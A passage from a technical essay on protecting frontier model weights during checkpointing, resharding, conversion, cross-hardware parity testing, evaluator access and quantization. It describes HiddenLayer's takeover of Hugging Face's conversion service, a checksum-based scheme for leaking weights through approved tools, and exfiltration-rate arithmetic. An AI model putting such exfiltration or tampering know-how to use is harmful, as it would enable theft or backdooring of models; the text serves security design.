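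Some spikes also depend on the particular state of one model. The flagship failed repeatedly at step 199,538 when it resumed from step 199,500, but passed that point when it resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Engineers can't study the step 199,500 checkpoint on a smaller model. DeepSeek's engineers stabilised their largest models partly by choosing each token's experts with slightly outdated weights. They say they don't fully understand why this helps, so it is hard to know what a smaller model would have to reproduce. In such cases the engineer has to work on the real weights, in an audited job or an isolated room, but neither the weights nor the tensors need to leave it.

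## Moving and converting checkpoints at ByteDance

Moving a model between clusters means running much the same program each time, unlike debugging, which calls for new code after every result. Nobody has to look at the weights during the move, although the task looks like a strong case for raw access because the program has to read every weight and write it out again.

### What a checkpoint contains

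Most of a checkpoint is the optimizer's state. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for the gradient's square. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, it updates the weight w by the rule

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The program computes with 16-bit weights because this is faster, but such weights are too coarse to update. Just above 1, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. The optimizer therefore updates a 32-bit master copy. Each parameter then takes up 2 bytes for the working weight and 4 each for the master copy, m and v, or 14 bytes in all.

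For a trillion parameters, that makes 14 TB. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports 13.8 TB for a model of this size. The storage test from MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, uses 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. The rest of a checkpoint is usually small: the step count, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data.

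A thief needs only the weights, and a 4-bit copy of them takes 500 GB, 1/28 of the checkpoint's size. If a company limited output to 1 percent of the checkpoint's size per year, 140 GB could leave each year, more than a quarter of the 4-bit copy.

Training programs also save checkpoints very often. MLCommons estimates, from Meta's 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 chips, that a cluster of that size should save about 155 times a day, and one with 100,000 chips about 967 times. Lockwood, of the storage company VAST Data, reports on 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production runs and concludes that even trillion-parameter models need "only" a few hundred gigabytes per second to save checkpoints. RAND's output-limited server sends out 111 bytes per second, which is far too slow for this, so checkpoint storage has to be inside the protected system. Each save is also another complete copy of the model,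 and several people can't approve a copy every nine minutes, so their approval has to cover the training job and the storage it writes to.

### Why engineers have to recut the tensors

No single chip can hold a trillion parameters and their optimizer state, so engineers divide the work in three ways at once. Tensor parallelism cuts individual tables of weights into strips, pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of chips, and data parallelism runs several copies of the whole arrangement on different training text. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 chips. The company split the tables 8 ways, divided the layers into 16 groups and ran 70 copies, so each chip held a 128th of the weights, about 3.2 billion.

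Every chip saves only its own share, because gathering everything in one place would hold up training. In a simple system, the resulting files fit only the layout that wrote them. If machines fail and the run continues on fewer chips, the saved pieces have the wrong shapes, and a program has to recut the tensors, which engineers call resharding. Wan and colleagues counted how often this happened on ByteDance's platform in six months, and measured how long the company's older method took:

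| Reason for resharding | Times in six months | Average time with the older method |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming pre-training | 1,870 | 31 minutes |
| Moving to another training stage | 13,080 | 11 minutes |
| Evaluating a model | 19,844 | 10 minutes |

This comes to about 190 a day, across many models for text, images and video. Hardware failures caused only some of the cases in the first row. Engineers also change the layout when they get more chips, lengthen the texts the model trains on, or try out a faster configuration. Fine-tuning and evaluation need fewer chips than pre-training, so almost every model is resharded even if nothing breaks.

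In the older method, engineers adapted scripts for each new kind of change. A separate job downloaded the checkpoint, split it differently and uploaded the result while the training or evaluation job waited. The scripts had to handle every component of the model under every kind of split, because some tables were split by rows, others by columns, and some small tensors not at all. The longest script had 3,193 lines. The worst feature for security was that each run left behind another complete copy of the checkpoint, which fitted only one layout.

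### How ByteCheckpoint reshards while loading

ByteCheckpoint makes the files independent of the layout. Each worker (the process that runs one chip) writes its numbers to its own files, and a global index describes every piece of every tensor. An index entry gives the tensor's name, where the piece begins within the full tensor, its size in each dimension, and which bytes of which file hold it.

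When a job starts with a new layout, each worker uses the index to find the saved pieces that overlap with the part it needs. A coordinator collects each worker's list of pieces, removes duplicates and sends the lists back. The workers then read their shares from storage, pass pieces to other workers that need them, and wait until all have finished.

Suppose four devices saved a table with 8 rows and 4 columns, two rows each, and two devices now load it, four rows each. If a saved piece starts at row a and has l rows, and the new device wants n rows starting at row b, the overlap runs from

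max(a, b) up to, but not including, min(a + l, b + n)

With rows counted from zero, the second new device has b = 4 and n = 4. The third saved piece has a = 4 and l = 2, so the overlap is rows 4 and 5, which is the whole piece. The first saved piece has a = 0, so the overlap would have to run from 4 up to 2, which means there is none. The second device therefore reads the third and fourth pieces, and the first device reads the first and second.

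If the two new devices split the table by columns instead, the same rule gives each device half of every saved piece. With 16-bit numbers stored row by row, the left half of each 16-byte piece is bytes 0 to 3 and 8 to 11. In both cases the calculation uses only names, positions and sizes, not the numbers in the table.

The optimizer's tables are harder to describe because some training software flattens them into one long list before dividing it. Half of a table with 3 rows and 2 columns is then one and a half rows, which isn't a rectangle, so ByteCheckpoint records it as two rectangles, one with two numbers and the other with one.

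Resharding a 70-billion-parameter model from 2,400 chips to 4,800 took 62 seconds, about half as long as with Megatron-LM's own checkpoint software. It took 401 seconds when the state of the program that feeds in training data was included. In the 405-billion-parameter run, each save took 51 seconds in total but interrupted training for only 0.59 seconds, and loading took 129 seconds. The team checked the results by running unit tests and looking at whether the loss curve continued smoothly after the change, neither of which requires anyone to see the weights.

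*Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) describes a different method, used in Microsoft's training library DeepSpeed. Workers save their pieces as usual, and a converter assembles them only when the layout changes. For each parameter tensor, it writes three complete files, one for the 32-bit weights and one for each of the two running averages. Converting directly between ten layouts would take 90 converters, while a common format needs only 20, one in each direction for each layout. Converting and loading took 1.14 to 1.37 times as long as an ordinary load. The developers of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, used the method in training. But for a trillion parameters, the converter leaves another 12 TB on disk, including a full set of weights. ByteCheckpoint is safer in this respect because it creates the new layout only in the chips' memory.

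### Errors in converting a model for serving

Software that serves a model often expects weight tables with different names, shapes and number formats than the training software used. A converter drops the optimizer state, renames tables, joins or splits them, and often stores the weights in fewer bits. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced 132 of 929 bugs in five widely used serving programs to this conversion. The converter crashed or hung in 110 cases and wrote a faulty model file in the other 22, 8 times without any warning. One converter accepted a damaged input file and produced a model file that appeared valid. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) found a larger share of wrong results, 33 percent of 200 failures, in converters for ONNX, a general format for exchanging models.

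Checking shapes catches only some of these errors. If a converter transposes a 4,096 by 1,024 table, swapping its rows and columns, the table no longer fits and the program stops, but a transposed square table still fits. For example, a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 3), while its transpose turns it into (1, 2). Wrong names can be just as hard to notice. An attention head's query and key tables often have the same shape, and if the converter exchanges them, each pair of tokens gets the score that belongs to the same pair in reverse order.

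Converting between formats of equal size can also reduce precision. FP16, another 16-bit format, has finer steps than BF16 but a narrower range, so a BF16 value of 100,000 becomes infinity and 0.00000001 becomes zero. In one of the bugs that Liu and colleagues cite, the converter stored the weights as 8-bit integers while the serving program worked in BF16, and the model produced the wrong tokens.

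A program can find most of these errors by itself. It can undo the renaming and transposing and compare the result with the original, number by number. If the conversion reduces precision, the program can measure the largest error in each tensor and compare the two versions' outputs on the same prompts. An engineer writing a new converter can test it on a small dummy model whose weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on, where a transposed table is easy to spot.

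### How a model file could take over Hugging Face's converter

Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, offered a service that converted models to Safetensors, a safer format it had developed that stores only numbers. Many models on the site used an older PyTorch format that can contain program code, which runs when somebody loads the file. Anyone could enter a model's name, and an official bot would send the owner a converted file to accept. But the service had to load the old file to convert it, so it could run any code the file contained.

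In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer published *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, which describes how its researchers took control of the converter with a model file containing hidden code. The code was able to disable a check that compared file sizes before and after conversion because the check was part of the same program. It also sent a web request from the live service to the researchers' server. An attacker could have used that route to steal the bot's access token, which was stored in the same environment, and then posed as the bot to offer altered models to any model owner on the site.

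In a replica of the service, the researchers' changes survived a page reload and affected later requests. An attacker could therefore have tampered with every model converted afterwards and stolen the credentials of users who converted private models. By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions, some of which Google and Microsoft had accepted. HiddenLayer did not take the token, and left open whether someone else already had. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the Safetensors software, had listed the same weakness in the conversion tool eleven months earlier.

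### Conversion as an audited job

A converter is an attractive target because it handles every weight of every model that passes through it. But it is also the clearest candidate to run as an audited job, because the engineer supplies so little input. In one command that Wan and colleagues give for their old scripts, the engineer sets two switches and six numbers that describe the old and new layouts. Those settings can come from outside the protected system, and everything else can stay inside it.

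Reviewers would check and sign one general program. ByteCheckpoint has about 20,000 lines of Python, which is a lot to review, but scripts that change with every situation would need a new review each time. The program would accept only data formats that can't contain code. For each model, it would start from a clean state, with no network connection and permission only to read one checkpoint and write one. Each of these rules would have blocked part of the attack on Hugging Face's service.

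The original and converted files would both stay in protected storage. A separate program, which a hijacked converter could not switch off, would compute a checksum for each tensor before and after conversion. A checksum is a short number calculated from data, and it almost certainly changes if any of the data changes. Resharding doesn't change the values, so the checksums must match once the separate program has put the pieces back in order. If the conversion changes the precision, the checksums can't match, so the program would measure the errors instead.

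The engineer would receive a fixed-format report listing the number of tensors, the number of mismatches, the largest error and the running time. At 1 KB per report, ByteDance's 190 conversions a day would produce 190 KB, which RAND's connection could send in half an hour. An attacker who filled every report with 4-bit weights would need 500 million reports to copy a trillion-parameter model.

A person still has to decide whether a new copy should exist. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise operations on the weights, at least one of them a custodian from the most strictly vetted group of staff. Two people can't carefully review 190 requests a day, but if the program reshards while loading, most of these requests create no lasting copy. The approvers could then focus on the copies that do last, such as a new version for serving, and record an owner and a deletion date for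 each. Deleting checkpoints would be a change for ByteDance, which moves older ones to slower disks but keeps them all so that engineers can trace problems later.

### Harmless operations in a harmful order

An intruder who controls the host computer could still combine approved operations to get data out. Suppose the company has approved a tool that reshards a model into any layout and another that returns the checksum of any piece. The intruder asks for a layout in which each piece contains only two 16-bit weights. Such a piece has about 4.3 billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can calculate all their checksums within minutes and find the one that matches. Repeating this for every piece reveals all the weights, even though neither tool returns any. A 32-byte checksum is eight times as large as the two weights, so an output limit would still slow the theft. The company could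 prevent it by keeping checksums inside and setting a minimum size for pieces.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two general defences. In the first, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) checks the sequence of tasks and blocks any order that hasn't been approved. The second fuses several kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, into one, which leaves no gap where an intruder could insert or rearrange steps. The company would have to verify that no fused kernel leaks data, alone or in combination with others. It could do this without the chip maker's help, but its own software might become more complicated.

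The draft standard lists as an open question whether such methods are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work. Conversion should be easier, since it always reads, re-splits, writes and checks the data in the same order. Existing tools would still need changes. The standard calls for chips to decrypt protected data only internally, where the host computer can't reach it, but ByteCheckpoint unpacks its files in the host's ordinary memory before copying them to the chips.

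### Failed jobs and distant sites

When a conversion fails, thousands of chips are often idle until the model loads. ByteCheckpoint retries failed transfers and logs the exact stage at which a worker failed. That log, together with the tensor's name and its expected and actual sizes, is often enough to find the cause, and an engineer can try to reproduce the failure on random weights. If a file is damaged, the job can fall back on an earlier checkpoint. The hardest failures appear only with the real weights, and they will create strong pressure to grant an exception for raw access.

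New model designs also cause delays. Wan and colleagues mention two newer forms of attention that arrange their tables differently, so the old scripts needed new code for each. A company that requires review would have to complete it before moving the first large model of a new design.

Moving a model to another site means shipping a full copy on encrypted disks, as the draft standard requires. RAND would let 50 GB a month out of its isolated network. At that rate, 2 TB of weights would take more than three years to transfer and a 14 TB checkpoint more than 23, so moving either one needs separate approval as a full copy. If the new site will only serve the model, the converter can remove the optimizer state first, which cuts the shipment from 14 TB to 2 TB or less.

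The chips that the draft standard calls for could also protect the disks in transit. Each chip can cryptographically prove its identity and which firmware it runs, which would let the sending site encrypt the copy so that only approved chips at the receiving site could decrypt it. A courier who stole the disks couldn't read them, but the company would still have to defend both sites.

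## Checking outputs across hardware and Anthropic's 2025 inference bugs

After a company converts a model and moves it to other chips, its engineers have to check that it still gives the same answers. They can't require identical outputs, because two correct programs running the same weights usually produce slightly different ones.

### Why the same weights give different outputs

Chips round the result of every addition, so a sum depends on the order in which a program adds the numbers. Suppose a format keeps three significant digits. 100 plus 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gives a more extreme case from ordinary computer arithmetic:

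(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A large model adds up thousands of products for every number in a layer's output. How a chip groups these additions depends on its kernels, compiler and built-in instructions, so results from different makes of chip will rarely match to the last digit.

The same chip can also answer the same question differently from one minute to the next. Thinking Machines Lab traced this to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. A large batch lets each core compute whole sums by itself, but a small one would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and adds the partial results at the end. A user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. People often attribute the variation to cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated one multiplication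 of two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

To see how much this matters, the lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks tokens, to zero, so the program always took the highest-scoring token. The lab still got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". When two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can decide which one the program picks, and it then picks all later tokens based on a different text.

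The lab's remedy is a set of kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, for example, they split a list of 1,000 earlier tokens into pieces of a fixed size, three of 256 and one of 232, instead of varying the number of pieces to keep the chip busy. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, with code that the lab had done little to optimise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, built on the method.

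This makes a system's outputs consistent with each other, but not with those from a different chip or software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs can also change a model's answers significantly. The effect is largest in reasoning models, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the course of a long chain of thought. A company that uses several kinds of chips therefore has to decide how much difference between outputs to accept, and a real fault can go unnoticed if its effect falls within that limit.

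### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the three overlapping bugs that kept it from meeting that aim in August and early September 2025.

| Fault | Models | Share of requests | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September; last platform repaired by 18 September |
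| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | no figure | 25 to 28 August (Opus), 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Likeliest tokens went missing | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | no figure | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

The first fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to the way Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests there. About 30 percent of the people who used the programming tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. On Amazon's and Google's cloud services, the fault affected at most 0.18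 percent and 0.0004 percent of requests, respectively.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. A feature meant to speed up the service occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September and now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys new software.

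User complaints prompted the search for all three faults. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when reports became more frequent and persistent. It does not explain how its engineers traced the complaints to the router or the wrong setting, but it describes the third fault in much more detail.

### A compiler bug behind an old workaround

To pick Claude's next token, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws only from those. This requires ranking the tokens by probability, which is awkward because Anthropic splits each model over dozens of chips and the probabilities end up on different ones.

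In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU implementation sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. The cause was mixed numerical precision. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's processors natively use 32-bit numbers, so the compiler, XLA, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, steps that had to agree on the most probable token compared numbers of different precision. For example, if the top token has a probability of 0.4020, BF16 rounds it to 0.40234, the nearest multiple of 1/512. If one step records 0.40234 as the maximum and the next looks for tokens at least that probable in 32 bits, it finds none and drops the top token.

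On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. The program used an approximate method to find the top tokens quickly, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. The method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

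This bug behaved differently depending on which operations ran just before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic first saw the effects in Haiku 3.5 and returned that model to the old code on 4 September. User reports then suggested that Opus 3 was affected too. Anthropic's engineers never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but withdrew the new code from that model as a precaution. They eventually reduced the bug to a short program, which gave correct results on an ordinary processor, and sent it to the Google engineers who had developed the algorithm. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use, and ran more of the operations in 32-bit precision.

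### Why the evaluations missed it

Before these incidents, Anthropic checked new software with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and released it to a small group first. It later concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Claude also often recovers from a single mistake, so the final answer can still be correct after a bad token.

A rough calculation shows how poorly a benchmark detects a fault like the first one. If a model normally gets 80 percent of the questions right and the fault ruins 0.8 percent of its answers, the score drops by 0.64 points. With 500 questions, the difference between the scores of two independent runs has a standard error of 2.5 points. For the drop to reach two standard errors, each run would need about 31,000 questions, and the test requests would have to pass through the faulty router. Anthropic has since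 begun running evaluations continuously on its live systems.

User conversations would have been better evidence, but the company's privacy and security rules limit when and how engineers may read them, especially if the user has not submitted them as feedback. Anthropic says this kept engineers from examining the problematic exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. In this case the restriction that slowed the engineers down was on user data, not on the weights. The steps of the investigation, as far as they can be reconstructed, needed the following:

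| Step | Real weights | Real user data |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing worse answers | no | yes, or reports from users |
| Finding misrouted requests | no | only a record of which server handled each request |
| Testing for stray characters | to run the model | no |
| Reproducing the missing tokens | to run the model | helpful but not sufficient |
| Isolating the bug in a short program | no | no |

Nobody had to read the value of a weight at any step. A mediated tool that takes prompts and returns text would be enough to investigate the stray characters. The missing tokens are harder to investigate because the engineers had to rearrange operations and change number formats around the suspect step, which requires audited jobs. Debugging tools could make the bug disappear, so a special debugging service might not have shown it. The job would have to run the same compiled program as the live service,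 under the same load.

Access to the weights would have been even less useful when users complained again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes in the product built around the model: a lower default for how long Claude thinks, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. The company could rule out the serving software immediately, but its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first. It found the damage from the brevity instruction only when it removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop.

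### What a parity test has to return

Engineers can look for such faults more directly with a parity test, which runs two versions of a model on the same fixed inputs and compares their internal values. Both versions should receive the same text at every position, even where they would have chosen different tokens, because otherwise the values after their first disagreement can't be compared.

One way to compare two sets of logits is to turn them into probabilities p and q and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

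D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is zero if they are equal. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 in one version and 0.59 and 0.41 in the other, D is about 0.0002. Thinking Machines Lab used this measure for reinforcement learning, in which one program generates answers and another trains the model on them. D stayed around 0.001 in a run that corrected for the mismatch. In a run without the correction it shot up at about the time training collapsed, and when the lab made the two programs match bit for bit it was exactly zero.

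The new version's outputs won't exactly match the trusted version's when the two run on different chips, so the engineers first have to measure how much difference is normal, as TTrace does. They can do this by running the trusted version at several batch sizes. If the new version differs from the trusted one by much more than that, they look for the first layer where the difference increases sharply.

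The result can be tiny. Recording the largest relative error in each layer of a 100-layer model takes 400 bytes in total. But a thousand prompts of a thousand tokens each produce 200 GB of logits at the sizes given earlier, not much less than a 4-bit copy of a 500-billion-parameter model. The comparison should therefore run inside the protected system, ideally with a few chips of each type in the same enclave. If the chips are at different sites, the engineers could send the other site only the 20 highest-scoring tokens at each position. That takes about 120 bytes per position, or 1.2 MB for 10,000 positions, which RAND's connection could carry in three hours at 400 KB per hour. The tool should also restrict who chooses the inputs, because carefully chosen inputs can reveal a layer's weights.

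Comparing logits would probably have exposed the corrupted output, given enough samples from the live configuration. It would have missed the bug in approximate ranking, because ranking happens after the logits are computed. Engineers could test for that bug without running a model by feeding made-up scores into the sampling code at many batch sizes and checking that it keeps the most likely token.

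### Moonshot's test of other companies' services

Outside testers can also check parity. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, and many companies now sell access to it, but the model was clearly less reliable on some of their services than on Moonshot's own. The differences were largest in tool calls, the structured messages a model outputs to make a program do something, such as run a search. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 fixed requests to a service and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's official service.

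Its first measure is whether the service's model calls a tool in the same cases as the official model. Precision P is the share of the service's tool calls where the official model also made one, and recall R is the share of the official model's calls that the service reproduced. The score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Because sampling is partly random, Moonshot's own service does not score 100 percent against itself. For the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, it averaged 84 percent and never fell below 82.71, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80. The second measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. In November 2025, the company Nebius scored 50.6 percent on the first measure and made about half as many calls as the official service. Several others passed the first test, but more than a quarter of their calls had the wrong format.

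Such a test shows that something is wrong but not where. An engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, another popular serving program, got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how the engineer found the causes, none of which were in the weights, by reading the model's input and output text. The most serious problem was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the user's text instead of replying. vLLM also garbled empty messages and rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the official pattern. Fixing these problems raised the number of valid calls to roughly 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service prevents with an extra filter.

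*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader version of the test, which Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6. It first checks that the service enforces the right settings, since wrong settings had caused many of the earlier complaints. It also includes long math problems, which expose memory faults and quantization damage that short tests don't reveal. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. A frontier company could check its own deployments the same way, without giving the testers anything a paying customer doesn't get.

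### Which evaluations need more than text

Engineers usually run such tests with an evaluation harness, a program that sends questions to a model and scores the answers. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, for example, is a harness version of Moonshot's first test and works with any service that accepts its requests. The harness needs only the model's text for this test, as it does for coding tasks, written answers and most tests of AI agents, so the weights can stay behind the ordinary interface.

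Some multiple-choice tests are scored from token probabilities rather than a written answer. The harness adds up the log probabilities of each option's tokens and counts the option with the highest total as the model's choice. An option whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 has a total of log 0.4, which beats log 0.18 for an option with 0.6 and 0.3. An interface that returns only generated text can't supply these numbers. An engineer could instead ask the model to name a letter, but the scores would no longer be comparable with older ones. The better solution is a mediated tool that takes the question and its options and returns one total for each option. The totals for ten thousand four-option questions come to 160 KB.

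A harness may also load the weights only because it was written for open models. It takes a model's name, downloads the files and runs everything in one process, which is convenient when the files are public. The scoring code itself doesn't use the weights. If engineers replace the loading step with calls to a protected service, the test stays the same, apart from the small numerical differences described above. Evaluators do need more access than this when they study activations or change the model, for instance by fine-tuning it to see what it could do without its safety training.

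### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators from outside the company often want to go further in the same way. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts for the British think tank RUSI, with support from Google. They distinguish three levels of access. At the first, evaluators send prompts and see the answers. The second adds access such as token probabilities, selected activations and the ability to fine-tune. The third includes the weights, gradients, training data and the company's internal documentation. They expect the third level to give the most accurate assessments, and cite Casper and colleagues, who consider the first inadequate for a rigorous audit.

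Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access helps an attacker. For model theft, they rate reading the model's internals as a high risk and ordinary querying as a medium one, because a competitor can train an imitation on the answers. Permission to change the weights is the most dangerous overall, since it lets someone plant a hidden behaviour or remove safeguards. They acknowledge that the ratings rest partly on expert opinion and on attacks that nobody has yet reported.

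Their third level combines permission to compute with the weights and permission to take a copy, which a company could grant separately. Evaluators who want gradients or activations need only the first. The report's list of safeguards includes secure enclaves, environments that allow no export, session logs and expiring credentials. These should remove much of the risk behind the high theft rating for reading internals. By contrast, when Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model in 2023, the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

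Bucknall and Trager's 2023 study of what researchers need divides access by activity instead of level. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, list the study's main categories as sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying. Dividing access by activity is more useful for designing an interface, since each activity could have its own tool. But Bucknall and Trager found little clarity about which functions would help researchers most. Kembery and colleagues also warn that the categories overlap, because someone with access to one part of a model may be able to infer another.

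In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from the non-profit evaluator METR would get access much like an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov, writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA in 2026, reports that their tools roughly match those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can remove narrow categories of information, such as details of its model architectures. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed scope.

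Embedding keeps copies of the weights in the building, but it makes outside access only as secure as staff access. If employees can read the weights freely, visitors with the same tools can too, and each visitor's account is another one that an intruder could take over. Six more users add little risk if employees already work through mediated tools and audited jobs. They would take up six of the 50 places that RAND would allow in an isolated network.

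It also moves the restriction from what evaluators can see to what they can publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much they depended on the removed evidence. Limiting the output's size would not have protected that kind of secret, because an insight that speeds up a competitor may be only a sentence long.

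## Quantized copies, a compression experiment and the Mistral leak

Before a model reaches customers, engineers often convert it once more by quantizing it to fewer bits per weight, which deliberately changes the values. A server reads the weights from memory repeatedly as it generates text, so a smaller copy runs faster and needs fewer chips, but it is also easier to steal.

### Scaling and rounding

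Suppose a program has to store the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.48 and 0.70 in 4 bits each. It uses 15 of the 16 possible patterns for the whole numbers from −7 to 7, and chooses a scale that puts the largest weight at 7:

s = 0.70 / 7 = 0.1

Dividing the weights by s gives 1.2, −3.1, 4.8 and 7, which round to 1, −3, 5 and 7. The program stores these four integers and the scale s. When the model runs, the program multiplies the integers by s to get 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so no weight is off by more than 0.02.

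If the last weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1 and the other three weights would all round to zero. In *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey of 200 works, Jokar (2026) identifies such outliers as the main obstacle to 4-bit quantization. The usual precaution is to give each small group of weights its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its group. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

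Many research methods also rotate the numbers before rounding them. One rotation turns 0.12, −0.31, 0.48 and 7.0 into roughly 3.6, −3.0, −3.8 and 3.5, which lowers the scale from 1 to 0.55. If the program rotates the layer's inputs in the same way, only the rounding changes the layer's output.

### How GPTQ corrects the rounding error

Rounding each weight to the nearest step ignores what the layer does with it. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced the method on which much later work builds. It goes through the model layer by layer and looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimise

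‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the layer's original table and X holds the inputs that the layer receives when the model reads some sample text. The rounded weights may differ from the originals, as long as the layer's output stays close.

GPTQ rounds one weight at a time and adjusts the rest of the row to make up for the error. After rounding weight w_q to ŵ_q, it adds to the weights it has not yet rounded

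δ = −(w_q − ŵ_q) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (column q of H⁻¹), with H = 2XXᵀ

The table H records which inputs tend to be large together. For example, suppose a row has two weights, 0.14 and 0.24, that must be rounded to multiples of 0.1. Plain rounding gives 0.1 and 0.2, so for the input (1, 1) the output drops from 0.38 to 0.30. If the two inputs are nearly always equal in the sample text, GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.1, which is 0.04 too low, and compensates by raising the second to about 0.28. That rounds to 0.3, and the output is 0.40. If the two inputs were unrelated, the formula would leave the second weight at 0.24. GPTQ therefore needs sample data as well as the weights.

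Frantar and colleagues quantized models using only 128 random excerpts from web pages, each 2,048 tokens long. They loaded one block of layers at a time onto a single chip and fed each block the outputs of the blocks they had already rounded, so that later layers could adapt to earlier errors. Quantizing Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT model took 4.2 hours.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

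| Bits per weight | Nearest rounding | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 8.34 | 8.34 |
| 4 | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 3 | about 7,300 | 8.68 |

The 4-bit copy made by rounding each weight to the nearest available value did worse than an unrounded OPT model with 13 billion parameters. The 3-bit copy made with GPTQ took up 63 GB and ran about three times as fast, on one chip instead of five.

At 2 bits, correcting quantization error after training may not be enough for a small model. In *Few Bits, One Law* (2026), GPTQ reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests from 65.1 to 38.0. Versions trained to work with 2-bit weights scored between 62.4 and 63.0.

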